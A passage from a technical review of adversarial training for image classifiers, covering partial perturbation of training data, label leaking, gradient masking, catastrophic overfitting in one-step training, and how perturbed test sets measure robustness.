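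Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021), in *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond*, give the same reason for recomputing perturbations at every iteration, but they argue for it without testing it. Kurakin and colleagues also attacked the current network at every training step, yet found that networks trained at a single ε became robust only at that ε, so they drew a new ε at random for each image. A set of perturbed copies made once, all at one ε, is likely to share this weakness.

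### Attacking a share of every minibatch

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet in minibatches of 32 and varied how many images in each minibatch they attacked, to see how large the perturbed fraction needs to be. The attack was a single step towards the least likely label, and each perturbed image replaced its clean original.

| Attacked images out of 32 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 2 | Accuracy at ε = 16 | Share of the full gain at ε = 16 |
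|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 31.5% | 29.7% | – |
| 4 | 78.3% | 71.7% | 65.8% | 78% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 73.2% | 70.5% | 89% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.4% | 99% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.0% | 100% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% | 100% |

Attacking all 32 images raised accuracy at ε = 16 by 46.1 percentage points, and attacking only four raised it by 36.1, or 78% as much. Attacking four caused no measurable loss of clean accuracy, since the 0.1-point difference is within the sampling error for 50,000 test images. Attacking more than 16 images barely improved accuracy under attack any further and lowered clean accuracy by up to 1.3 points, so Kurakin and colleagues settled on 16.

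The fraction of attacked images mattered less for small perturbations. At ε = 2, four attacked images per minibatch already gave 96% of the full gain. A likely reason is that Kurakin and colleagues drew ε from a distribution between 0 and 16 that favoured small values. Only about 9% of attacked images had an ε above 12, so with four attacked images per minibatch, the network saw one perturbed that strongly in roughly every third minibatch.

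Training took about 150,000 updates on 50 machines, each with its own minibatch, which comes to roughly 190 passes through ImageNet. Because four of every 32 images were perturbed, the network saw each training image in perturbed form more than 20 times. The result therefore supports perturbing each image less often, but it does not show whether some images can be left unperturbed throughout training.

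A larger problem with these figures is that the test used the same one-step attack as training. Against the iterative version at ε = 16, a network trained with 16 attacked images per minibatch classified only 1.5% of images correctly. The table measures how many attacked examples a network needs to learn to handle one weak attack, and a stronger attack might require a larger fraction.

### Separate portions for FGSM, BIM and PGD

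Giving FGSM, BIM and PGD separate portions of the training data adds limited coverage of threats, because with the same perturbation budget all three are methods for the same maximisation and overlap a great deal. Splitting the data also changes the objective. Suppose that for a typical image the loss is 0.4 under FGSM, 0.9 under BIM and 1.0 under PGD. With equal portions, training lowers the average, 0.77, whereas min-max training would lower the largest, 1.0. A developer could get closer to the min-max objective by running all three attacks on each image and training on whichever gives the highest loss, but this takes more computation.

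Some results from Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a separate FGSM portion adds little. A network they trained only on one-step attacks towards the least likely label had 72.2% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16, compared with 36.7% for a standard network. They concluded that training on any single one-step attack is enough to resist all of them. Their figures don't fully support this, because a network trained on FGSM with the model's predicted label in place of the true one reached only 40.0%. The choice of attack matters, and stating only that 30% of the data was perturbed "with FGSM, BIM and PGD" leaves out how much came from the stronger two.

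### Attacking a fixed set of images

Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, asked whether robustness extends to images that a model has never seen under attack. Before training, they divided the data into a set A, which they attacked, and a set B, which they left clean:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, w_A\,\mathbf{1}[(x,y)\in A]\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;+\; w_B\,\mathbf{1}[(x,y)\in B]\; L(\theta, x, y)\Big].$$

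Each image contributes to only one of the two terms, whereas in Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum every image contributes both a clean loss and a loss under attack. The weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ are both 1 unless stated otherwise.

For the main experiments on CIFAR-10, Losch and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network with seven-step PGD and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which is a much harder test than the training attack. A standard model scores close to 0% on it. They used a tenth of the test images to choose which checkpoint to keep and the rest for the final measurement.

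In the first experiment, set A was a single class. Attacking only the cats during training gave the model 37.8% robust accuracy on the other nine classes, and attacking only the cars gave 17.1%. Attacking any one of the remaining eight classes gave between 21.9% (trucks) and 34.9% (dogs). A model therefore does not have to learn robustness separately for each class.

Difficulty explains better than visual similarity which classes help most. Attacking cars gave 35% robust accuracy on trucks, while attacking cats gave 53% and attacking birds 56%. Losch and colleagues measured difficulty by the entropy of a standard classifier's output probabilities, averaged over its training. The entropy is 0.69 if the classifier splits its probability evenly between two classes, and 0.06 if it gives one of them 99%. The animal classes had higher entropy than the vehicles, and attacking them helped the other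 classes more.

How far robustness spreads also depends on the perturbation budget. Attacking only cats gave 58.0% on the other classes at ε = 0.25, but 12.0% at ε = 1.0. Attacking only cars at ε = 1.0 gave 3.1%.

Robust accuracy on the attacked class was higher than under full adversarial training. Losch and colleagues found that it reached 50% for cats when they were the only class attacked during training, and 41% when all classes were attacked. For cars, the figures were 94% and 85%. This may be because the model learns to favour the attacked class whenever an image is perturbed, which would raise accuracy on that class at the expense of the others.

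Spreading the attacks over all classes works better than attacking one class. On CIFAR-10, attacking the 5,000 training images of cats gave 39.0% robust accuracy over all ten classes, while attacking the 5,000 images with the highest entropy, whatever their class, gave 52.1%. Robust accuracy rose to 59.1% with 10,000 attacked images and 66.3% with 25,000, compared with 69.0% when all 50,000 were attacked. Attacking half the images therefore gave 96% of the robust accuracy achieved by attacking all of them, and attacking a tenth gave 76%. Attacking half also came close to full adversarial training on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

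Choosing images at random worked about as well as choosing the hardest ones, at every size of A and on all three data sets. Choosing the easiest images worked much worse. Losch and colleagues, who had expected images near the decision boundary to matter most, conjecture that variety among the attacked images matters more. This would also explain why attacking 5,000 cat images helps less than attacking 5,000 images from mixed classes.

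Choosing images at random can also be safer. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, attacking only the hardest tenth of the images could produce a model with 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Using more, smaller attack steps reduced the problem but did not remove it. Choosing images at random or easiest-first never caused this collapse.

### Carrying robustness over to a new task

Developers often train a network on a large data set and then adapt it to a smaller one. Losch and colleagues tested whether adversarially perturbing only part of the training data produces a network good enough for this. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 or the ImageNet subset, froze its internal features, and trained only a small new classifier on those features for another data set, such as CIFAR-10 or a collection of flower photographs.

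With equal weights, robustness transferred poorly when A was small because the clean images dominated the loss. Setting $w_A = |B|/|A|$ gives both sets the same total weight. With 10 of the 100 classes attacked, $w_A$ is 9, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 8% to 30%. But $w_A$ falls below 1 once A is larger than B. With 90 classes attacked, it would be only 0.11, which loses much of the benefit. Losch and colleagues got the best results by multiplying this weight by a factor that grew from 2 for 10 attacked classes to 10 for 90.

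With the heavier weighting, attacking 30% of the images roughly matched full adversarial training on the new tasks. Choosing the images at random was again competitive, and for the flowers it was consistently better than choosing by entropy. On the original task, the heavier weighting lowered accuracy on the unattacked classes, both on clean images and under attack. This weighting suits a developer who wants robust features to reuse and does not need the original classifier.

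### Choosing images to save time

Losch and colleagues chose which training examples to perturb before training began, to study how robustness spreads. Other researchers used the model to select the examples during training, mainly to save computation.

*BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts images into three groups by how the current model classifies them. The model misclassifies *outliers* even without an attack, classifies *boundary* images correctly only when they are clean, and classifies *robust* images correctly with or without an attack. An image can change groups as the model improves.

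One experiment tested which group needs attacking by training networks on MNIST with ε = 0.3 and withholding the attack from one group at a time. Training with a seven-step attack on every image gave 90.6% robust accuracy against PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Without attacks on the boundary images, no setting got above 40%. The best result without attacks on the robust images was 89.2%, and the best without attacks on the outliers was about one point above the baseline.

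Hua and colleagues had sorted the images by running a ten-step attack on each one, but doing so in ordinary training would cancel the computation saved. BulletTrain estimates the groups from the model's outputs on clean images alone. For each image, it calculates the variance of the class probabilities, which for ten classes ranges from 0 when all are equal to 0.09 when one class has all the probability. It makes the value negative if the prediction is wrong. Negative values mark outliers, low positive values mark likely boundary images, and high positive values mark likely robust images. BulletTrain sets the cut-off between boundary and robust images using the model's accuracy on recent perturbed minibatches. It then uses the most attack steps on boundary images and the fewest on outliers. Hua and colleagues report that this made two variants of adversarial training 2.2 times faster on CIFAR-10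 with no loss of clean or robust accuracy.

This is consistent with the finding that random choice works as well as hardest-first. A random sample contains boundary images in proportion to their number, so the model still trains on them. The images with the highest entropy may also include many outliers, and attacking outliers has little benefit, according to Hua and colleagues' MNIST results.

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, choose images by their effect on the parameters. They look for a *coreset*, a small weighted set of images whose combined gradient is close to that of the whole training set:

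$$\min_{S,\gamma}\; \Big\lVert \sum_{i\in V} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i) - \sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_j+\delta_j, y_j)\Big\rVert.$$

Here $V$ is the whole training set, $S$ is the coreset, and $\gamma_j$ is the weight of image $j$. Suppose two images each have the gradient (2, 0) and two others each have (0, 1), so the four gradients sum to (4, 2). One image of each kind, each weighted by 2, gives the same sum, but two images of the same kind cannot.

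The method first trains on all the data for some passes. It then attacks the whole training set, computes gradients for the last layer only, and picks a coreset with a greedy algorithm, since finding the best one is intractable. It trains on only the coreset for the next several passes, with new attacks, and then selects a new coreset. Dolatabadi and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex, the gap between the best model found and the optimum is at most a term that shrinks with the number of steps plus a term proportional to the average gradient mismatch. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee this bound for them.

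In most of their experiments, training on coresets of 30% to 50% of the data was two to three times faster. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and ℓ∞ PGD, a coreset of half the data cut training from 293 to 148 minutes. Clean accuracy fell from 83.1% to 80.7%, but robust accuracy rose from 41.4% to 45.2%. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy fell from 45.5% to 42.2%. They measured these accuracies with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts, not with AutoAttack.

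A simpler way to save time is to train for fewer passes. When Dolatabadi and colleagues trained the larger network on all the data for half as many passes, it reached 48.9% robust accuracy in 1,024 minutes. The coreset run with the original number of passes took 1,364 minutes and reached 42.2%. Robust accuracy had probably peaked and then fallen in the longer runs, a decline that Wei and colleagues also observed. This may also be why a coreset seemed to improve the smaller network. Combining the coreset with the shorter schedule gave 49.0% in 523 minutes, so coresets appear to save time. However, the fairest comparison would be a run on all the data with a quarter of the original number of passes.

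Using an attack that needs less computation shortens training further. Training with a one-step attack from a random start brought the smaller network to 47.5% robust accuracy in 31 minutes, and using a coreset reduced this to 16 minutes at about the same accuracy. However, one-step training can suddenly collapse, leaving the model with no resistance to stronger attacks.

Dolatabadi and colleagues ran two further experiments on how to set up a perturbed subset. In the first, they added the images outside the coreset back in as clean examples, which raised clean accuracy from 80.7% to 84.3% but lowered robust accuracy from 45.2% to 40.1%. Two models with half their data attacked can therefore differ by about five points in robust accuracy, depending on whether the developer leaves out the other half or includes it as clean examples. In the second, they varied how often they chose a new coreset.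 Robust accuracy was 49.8% when they chose one after every pass through the data and 49.0% when they chose one after every tenth pass. A coreset therefore stays useful for a while, provided that the perturbations are fresh.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also found that coresets gave lower robust error than a random choice of the same size. This may differ from Losch and colleagues' result because, in Dolatabadi and colleagues' method, the model never sees the rejected images between selections, even in clean form, so a poor choice does more harm. Losch and colleagues mention a related approach, data pruning by Kaufmann and colleagues (2022), which removes more and more training images as training goes on.

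More recent work also supports informed choice, though with weaker evidence. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) compute the clean loss on each whole minibatch but attack only a quarter of its images. They choose which images to attack with probability inversely proportional to the size of the margin, which is the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. If four images have margins of 0.5, 1, 5 and 10, their chances of being drawn first are about 61%, 30%, 6% and 3%.

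On CIFAR-10, this method reached 40.3% robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 38.0% for attacking every training image and 30.2% for attacking a random quarter. The ten-point gap between informed and random choice is hard to reconcile with Losch and colleagues' results. Attacking fewer images normally raises clean accuracy, but the random-choice model had only 71.3%, compared with 78.7% for the model trained with every image attacked. This suggests that something else went wrong in training the random-choice model. Ye and colleagues state that they evaluated with AutoAttack, but their tables include only the PGD results.

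Ye and colleagues also save less time than they claim. Based on the number of gradient computations, their method should take about a third as long as full adversarial training with the same ten-step attack. They describe the measured saving as nearly twofold, but training time fell by only 22%, from 256 to 199 minutes.

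## When the model learns the training attack instead of robustness

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbations that the training attack finds. It can do this by making the model resist every perturbation in the budget, or by changing the model so that the attack finds only harmless ones. The training loss falls in both cases. Training changes how well the attack works, so the assumption that the attack finds nearly the worst perturbation may hold at first and fail later.

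Researchers distinguish three such failures. In *label leaking*, the attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the model learns to infer the label from the perturbation. In *gradient masking*, the shape of the loss near each input misdirects gradient-based attacks, although harmful perturbations remain within the budget. In *catastrophic overfitting*, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero within a few epochs (passes through the data), while accuracy under the one-step training attack stays high. The failures can overlap. For example, a model that has undergone catastrophic overfitting also has masked gradients.

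### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on FGSM examples and found that it classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. It classified 76.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly, and 87.0% of FGSM images at ε = 16. On the 50,000 validation images, it made about 11,700 errors without the perturbation and 6,500 with it, so the perturbation must have corrected at least 5,200 errors.

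Kurakin and colleagues attribute this effect to FGSM making a simple, predictable change that depends on the true label. Suppose one pixel has the same value in every clean image, so it carries no information about the label. Let $t$ be the change to this pixel, and suppose a two-class model adds $10t - 5000t^3$ to its score, where a score above zero means "positive". On clean images, $t = 0$ and the pixel adds nothing. The slope there is 10, so when the label is positive, FGSM lowers the pixel to lower the score. With ε = 0.1, however, the pixel ends at $t = -0.1$, where it adds −1 + 5 = +4. When the label is negative, FGSM raises the pixel and it adds −4. If a positive image has a clean score of −1, the model misclassifies it, but FGSM raises the score to +3 and corrects the error (ignoring the changes to other pixels).

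An attack that uses the model's own prediction in place of the true label can't correct errors this way. In the example, the model predicts "negative", so the attack raises the pixel, the score falls to −5, and the answer stays wrong. Kurakin and colleagues recommend this substitution for testing. For training, they got better results by moving images towards a label other than the true one. A network trained on images moved one step towards a random label correctly classified 76.4% of clean images and 72.5% of FGSM images at ε = 16, about the same as the network trained towards the least likely label. With 1,000 classes, such a target reveals very little about the correct label. The effect also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

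Labels can leak even when accuracy on perturbed images is no higher than on clean images. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed the leak because the attack caused many more errors than it corrected.

### Gradient masking

Training towards the least likely label prevents label leaking, but it did not make Kurakin and colleagues' network robust. At ε = 16, the network's accuracy under the iterative version of its training attack was 1.5%, hardly better than the standard model's 0.7%. Under BIM it scored 23.2%, slightly below the standard model's 25.9%. Even at ε = 2, adversarial training raised accuracy under the iterative least-likely attack only from 23.3% to 29.1%.

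Kurakin and colleagues suggested that robustness to iterative attacks might require much larger networks. They also noted that iterative attacks transfer poorly between models, and took this as some protection against attackers who cannot see the target's gradients. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, gave a less favourable explanation. Training on one-step examples can bring its loss close to zero with a robust model, but also with a model $f$ for which

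$$L\big(f(x_{\text{one-step}}),\, y\big) \;\ll\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution a degenerate minimum, where the model makes the one-step attack produce weak perturbations instead of learning to resist strong ones.

The pixel from the earlier example also shows this for a positive image with a clean score of +1. FGSM lowers the pixel and the score rises to +5, so the model appears robust. But raising the pixel by 0.1 would lower the score to −3 and cause an error. BIM with small steps also misses this error, because it starts by lowering the pixel and stops near $t = -0.026$, where the score is still about +0.83. PGD finds the error only if it starts above $t = +0.026$, which a uniform random start does 37% of the time. With ten restarts, it finds the error about 99% of the time.

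Tramèr and colleagues found several signs of masking in Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached in a standard Inception v3, but only 7% in the adversarially trained network. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradients were larger than in the standard network (0.17 against 0.10 on average), but they were a poor guide to where the loss was high.

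A small change to the attack confirmed this. Tramèr and colleagues first moved every pixel by half the budget in a random direction, then computed the gradient there and used the other half for a step towards the least likely label. This still takes only one gradient computation, but it raised the adversarially trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps of the same size raised it only to 58.3%, so a random first step worked better against this network than one that followed the gradient. Against the standard network, two gradient steps worked better, giving an error rate of 86.3%, compared with 80.0% for the attack with a random first step.

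Transfer attacks, which don't use the network's own gradients, exposed the weakness. One-step perturbations computed on a standard Inception v4 gave the adversarially trained network an error rate of 36.3%, about ten points higher than white-box perturbations computed on the network itself, which are normally stronger. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were also weak against other models, giving Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from a standard Inception v3. This is evidence that training had weakened the attack, since a network that had only learned to resist ordinary perturbations should still produce perturbations that fool other models.

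### Training on perturbations from other models

A model can weaken the training attack only if the attack uses that model's gradients. Tramèr and colleagues therefore took some of the perturbations from other networks that were already trained and held fixed, a method called *ensemble adversarial training*. In each minibatch, they replaced half the images with one-step adversarial examples generated from a network chosen at random from the current one and two or three fixed ones. A developer could compute the fixed networks' perturbations once, before training. These perturbations do not adapt to the model during training, which is normally a disadvantage, but here it stops the model from weakening them.

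Tramèr and colleagues tested the method with attacks transferred from three networks not used in training. For each defended network, they report the error rate under the most damaging of 20 such attacks at ε = 16.

| Network and training | Clean error | White-box one-step error | Worst transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, own perturbations | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
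| Inception v3, own and two other networks' | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, own and three other networks' | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, own perturbations | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, own and two other networks' | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

For the larger network, ensemble training cut the worst transfer error from 34.5% to 27.0% and raised clean error by only 0.4 points. Adding a third fixed network to the Inception v3 ensemble helped very little against transferred attacks and made the model considerably less robust to the white-box one-step attack, because a smaller share of the examples came from the model itself. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from separating the attack from the model, and that varying the perturbations adds little.

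Ensemble training reduced masking. In Inception ResNet v2, the loss caused by the one-step attack rose from 8% to 14% of the loss caused by the iterative attack. But ensemble training gave no protection against strong white-box attacks. Error rates under the iterative attack and the attack with a random first step were about the same as for the network trained only on its own perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues also proved a bound on the error under future transfer attacks, but it assumes that those attacks are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training, and a developer can't check that assumption in advance.

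The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 was also tested in a 2017 competition, where it came first of 70 entries in the opening round. Its accuracy averaged 95.3% under the other competitors' attacks, on images chosen to be easy. The winner of the final round, which used a different defence based on removing noise, had the same average but scored as low as 11.8% against some attacks. The entry with the best worst-case result randomly altered images before passing them to the ensemble-trained network, and scored at least 53.6% against every attack. A defence can therefore have a high average accuracy over many submitted attacks even if one of them nearly always succeeds.

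### The sudden collapse of one-step training

For some time researchers regarded FGSM training as ineffective against PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) argued that it often works at first and then fails abruptly, which they called catastrophic overfitting. Unlike in ordinary overfitting, accuracy under PGD falls to 0% even on the training images. *Robust overfitting* is a different problem, in which robust accuracy on new inputs declines gradually.

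Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded the collapse in a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Around the 23rd epoch, test accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD but rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM, so a developer who tested only with FGSM, the training attack, would have missed the loss of robustness. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, which shows that FGSM had been solving the inner maximisation well.

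Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the change to how close to linear the loss is around each input. FGSM finds the perturbation that most increases the loss if the gradient is the same everywhere within the perturbation budget. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients at the input and at a random nearby point, which they called *gradient alignment*. It dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

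The same collapse occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. A slight change to the image switched many of the network's units on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting the edge-detecting filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the researchers could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse.

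### Random starts, and why they help

Wong and colleagues repaired FGSM training by starting from a random point in the budget:

$$\delta = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\eta + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+\eta,\, y))\big), \qquad \eta_i \sim \text{Uniform}[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon].$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ works as in PGD. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, plain FGSM training ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. Adding a random start raised accuracy to 44.01% with a step of 8/255 and 46.06% with a step of 10/255, but it was 0.00% again with a step of 16/255.

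The form of the random start affects how robust a network becomes from one-step training. Tramèr and colleagues earlier trained an MNIST network on a one-step attack with a random first step of ε/2, and it scored over 90% under that attack but 18.0% under PGD. When Wong and colleagues repeated this kind of training ten times, robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36.1 points, so some runs must have failed and others succeeded. Starting from a random point anywhere in the perturbation budget and taking a full step gave an average of 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

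Wong and colleagues thought the random start helps because it varies the perturbations, whereas a model trained with plain FGSM might learn to resist only changes of exactly +ε or −ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD but setting every pixel's final change to +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so a lack of intermediate values does not cause the collapse.

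They proposed that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. With a budget of 8 and a step of +10, a pixel that starts at −8 ends at +2, and only pixels that start at −2 or above reach the limit of +8. The typical change (the root mean square) is about 7.1 instead of 8, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With a step of 16, every pixel reaches the limit, which fits Wong and colleagues' failed run. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start gave 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

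With a random start, FGSM training still fails, but at a somewhat larger perturbation budget. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 experiments, the random start raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from ε = 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. Training with two-step PGD also collapsed at larger budgets. On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, the random start seemed to do harm, since training collapsed after three epochs with it but not without it. However, they did not repeat the run.

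### Later repairs

*GradAlign*, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}_{x,y,\eta}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big].$$

GradAlign directly maintains the condition under which FGSM is accurate. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs. But differentiating a gradient made training take about three times as long as with plain FGSM. Since plain FGSM training uses two gradient computations per update, GradAlign's computation is roughly equivalent to six, compared with eight for seven-step PGD.

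N-FGSM, introduced in *Make Some Noise* (2022), is a simpler method that adds random noise to the image as data augmentation and applies the FGSM step to the noisy image. The noise may exceed ε, and the method does not clip the result. With noise of up to 2ε per pixel, the typical total change is about 1.5ε, which is larger than in plain FGSM, so perturbation length cannot fully explain the collapse. The noise may instead help by keeping the loss smooth. Niu, Zhang and colleagues support this idea in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022). They simplified GradAlign in stages and report that adding noise to the images was enough, without any alignment penalty.

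Other researchers have changed the step size. *SORA* (2026), a paper on one-step training, describes one method that chooses the step size by reinforcement learning and another that skips updates where the gradient is negligible.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) examines individual training examples and finds that, as the collapse approaches, the attack lowers the loss on some images instead of raising it, as in the single-pixel example. Training on these "abnormal" examples distorts the decision boundary further, which creates more of them. At ε = 16/255 on a ResNet, FGSM training with a random start collapsed in the ninth epoch, and Lin reports that a penalty suppressing abnormal examples prevented this. Lin also attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", patterns that let the network withstand the training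 attack without becoming robust. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a model learns to respond to a planted trigger. In both accounts, as in label leaking, the network responds to a pattern left by the attack.

### Why training does not undo the collapse

The accounts so far mostly concern how the collapse begins. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asked why a model that was robust one epoch earlier does not recover. He retrained a network with plain FGSM and saved its parameters every 100 minibatches, along with a running average of them. Within one 100-minibatch interval, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. The averaged parameters kept a robust accuracy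 of 44% to 46% throughout.

Pan then moved in small steps from the averaged parameters to the collapsed ones. Along the whole path, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. Training reverses a change only if the change raises the training loss, and this one barely raised it. Pan states the theory informally and does not prove it for real networks, but the measurements explain well why the collapse persists.

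Pan also showed that a weak iterative attack can miss the collapse. Once the model had lost its robustness, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%. The cosine of the angle between the FGSM and PGD directions gave some advance warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 minibatches before the collapse. Measurements taken once per epoch would usually miss this drop.

Pan's remedy is to test the network with ten-step PGD on validation images after each epoch, and to replace its parameters with their running average if accuracy has dropped more than eight points below its best. In one run with this threshold, the reset came in time and the model reached 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a ten-point threshold, the same run reset one epoch later and ended at 7.9%. The reset works only if the averaged parameters are still robust, so it did not work for plain FGSM training,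 where the average eventually loses its robustness too. Pan combined the reset with a one-step method that penalizes differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images.

### The case for repaired one-step training

Wong and colleagues argued that developers do not need a strong attack during training, as long as they use one for testing. Their best evidence comes from small MNIST networks, where they could compute the exact worst case by integer programming. At ε = 0.1, the FGSM-trained network was provably correct on 96.8% of images and the PGD-trained one on 96.7%. Gradient masking cannot explain this result because the verification does not use gradients. However, exact verification was too slow at ε = 0.3, the budget used in training, and on larger data sets.

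On CIFAR-10, their FGSM training took 12 minutes and gave 46.1% robust accuracy, while seven-step PGD training took 69 minutes and gave 50.7%. The original PGD training took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Most of the speed-up since then came from better learning-rate schedules and lower-precision arithmetic, not from the change of attack. With those improvements applied to both methods, FGSM training reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes and PGD training in 17.5, so FGSM was slightly less than three times as fast.

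Later methods have nearly closed the accuracy gap at this budget. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares more than twenty fast methods using the same architectures and training schedules, with no extra data. Pan, a co-author of the benchmark, reports its AutoAttack results alongside his own, all at ε = 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet contains small images in 200 classes, and LIET is a 2025 one-step method based on removing label information.

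| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD with averaged parameters | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

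The last row is the fairer comparison, because averaging the parameters improved PGD training by about six points on CIFAR-10 without changing the attack. The best one-step methods do about as well as the method in that row. Pan's method took 1.05 hours per run, compared with about two hours for PGD training and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest of the other fast methods.

The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which is why plain FGSM scores 37% on CIFAR-10 rather than near zero. This selection hides many collapses, but runs still differ widely. FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.3 points on CIFAR-10. A noise-based version of Lin's method averaged 8.7% on Tiny-ImageNet with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, so it probably failed in some runs even at this moderate budget.

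Single-step training is also less competitive at larger perturbation budgets. At ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.2% robust accuracy from random-start single-step training stopped before it collapsed, and 30.7% from ten-step PGD training. GradAlign narrows this gap, but it uses much of the computation that single-step training saves.

Even at 8/255, there is limited evidence that the newest method is reliable. Pan's method did not collapse in any of four CIFAR-10 runs, but he calculates that this is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. Without the reset, his method collapsed in half its runs. In one collapsed run, the model kept high accuracy under ten-step PGD on the validation images while its robustness on the test images disappeared, so the check that triggers the reset would not have detected the collapse.

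## What a perturbed test set measures

Suppose a developer reports that adversarial training raised accuracy on perturbed data from 50% to 70%. The claim has no definite meaning until the developer states which model's gradients produced the perturbations, which attack and budget were used, how many steps and restarts the attack had, and which test inputs were perturbed. Any of these choices can change the result by many percentage points, even if the two models stay the same.

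### Fixed and regenerated test sets

Write $A_g$ for an attack that uses the gradients of a model $g$. The accuracy of a model $f$ on the perturbed inputs is then

$$\text{acc}(f \mid g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(A_g(x_i)) = y_i].$$

Let $s$ be the standard model, $r$ the adversarially trained one, and acc(a | b) the accuracy of model a on inputs perturbed to attack model b. With a *fixed perturbed test set*, the developer perturbs the test inputs once, usually to attack $s$, and tests both models on the results. When the attack targets $s$, this compares acc(s | s) with acc(r | s). With a *regenerated perturbed test set*, the developer perturbs the inputs separately to attack each model, which compares acc(s | s) with acc(r | r). The standard model's score is the same in both comparisons, so the methods differ only in how they test the adversarially trained model.

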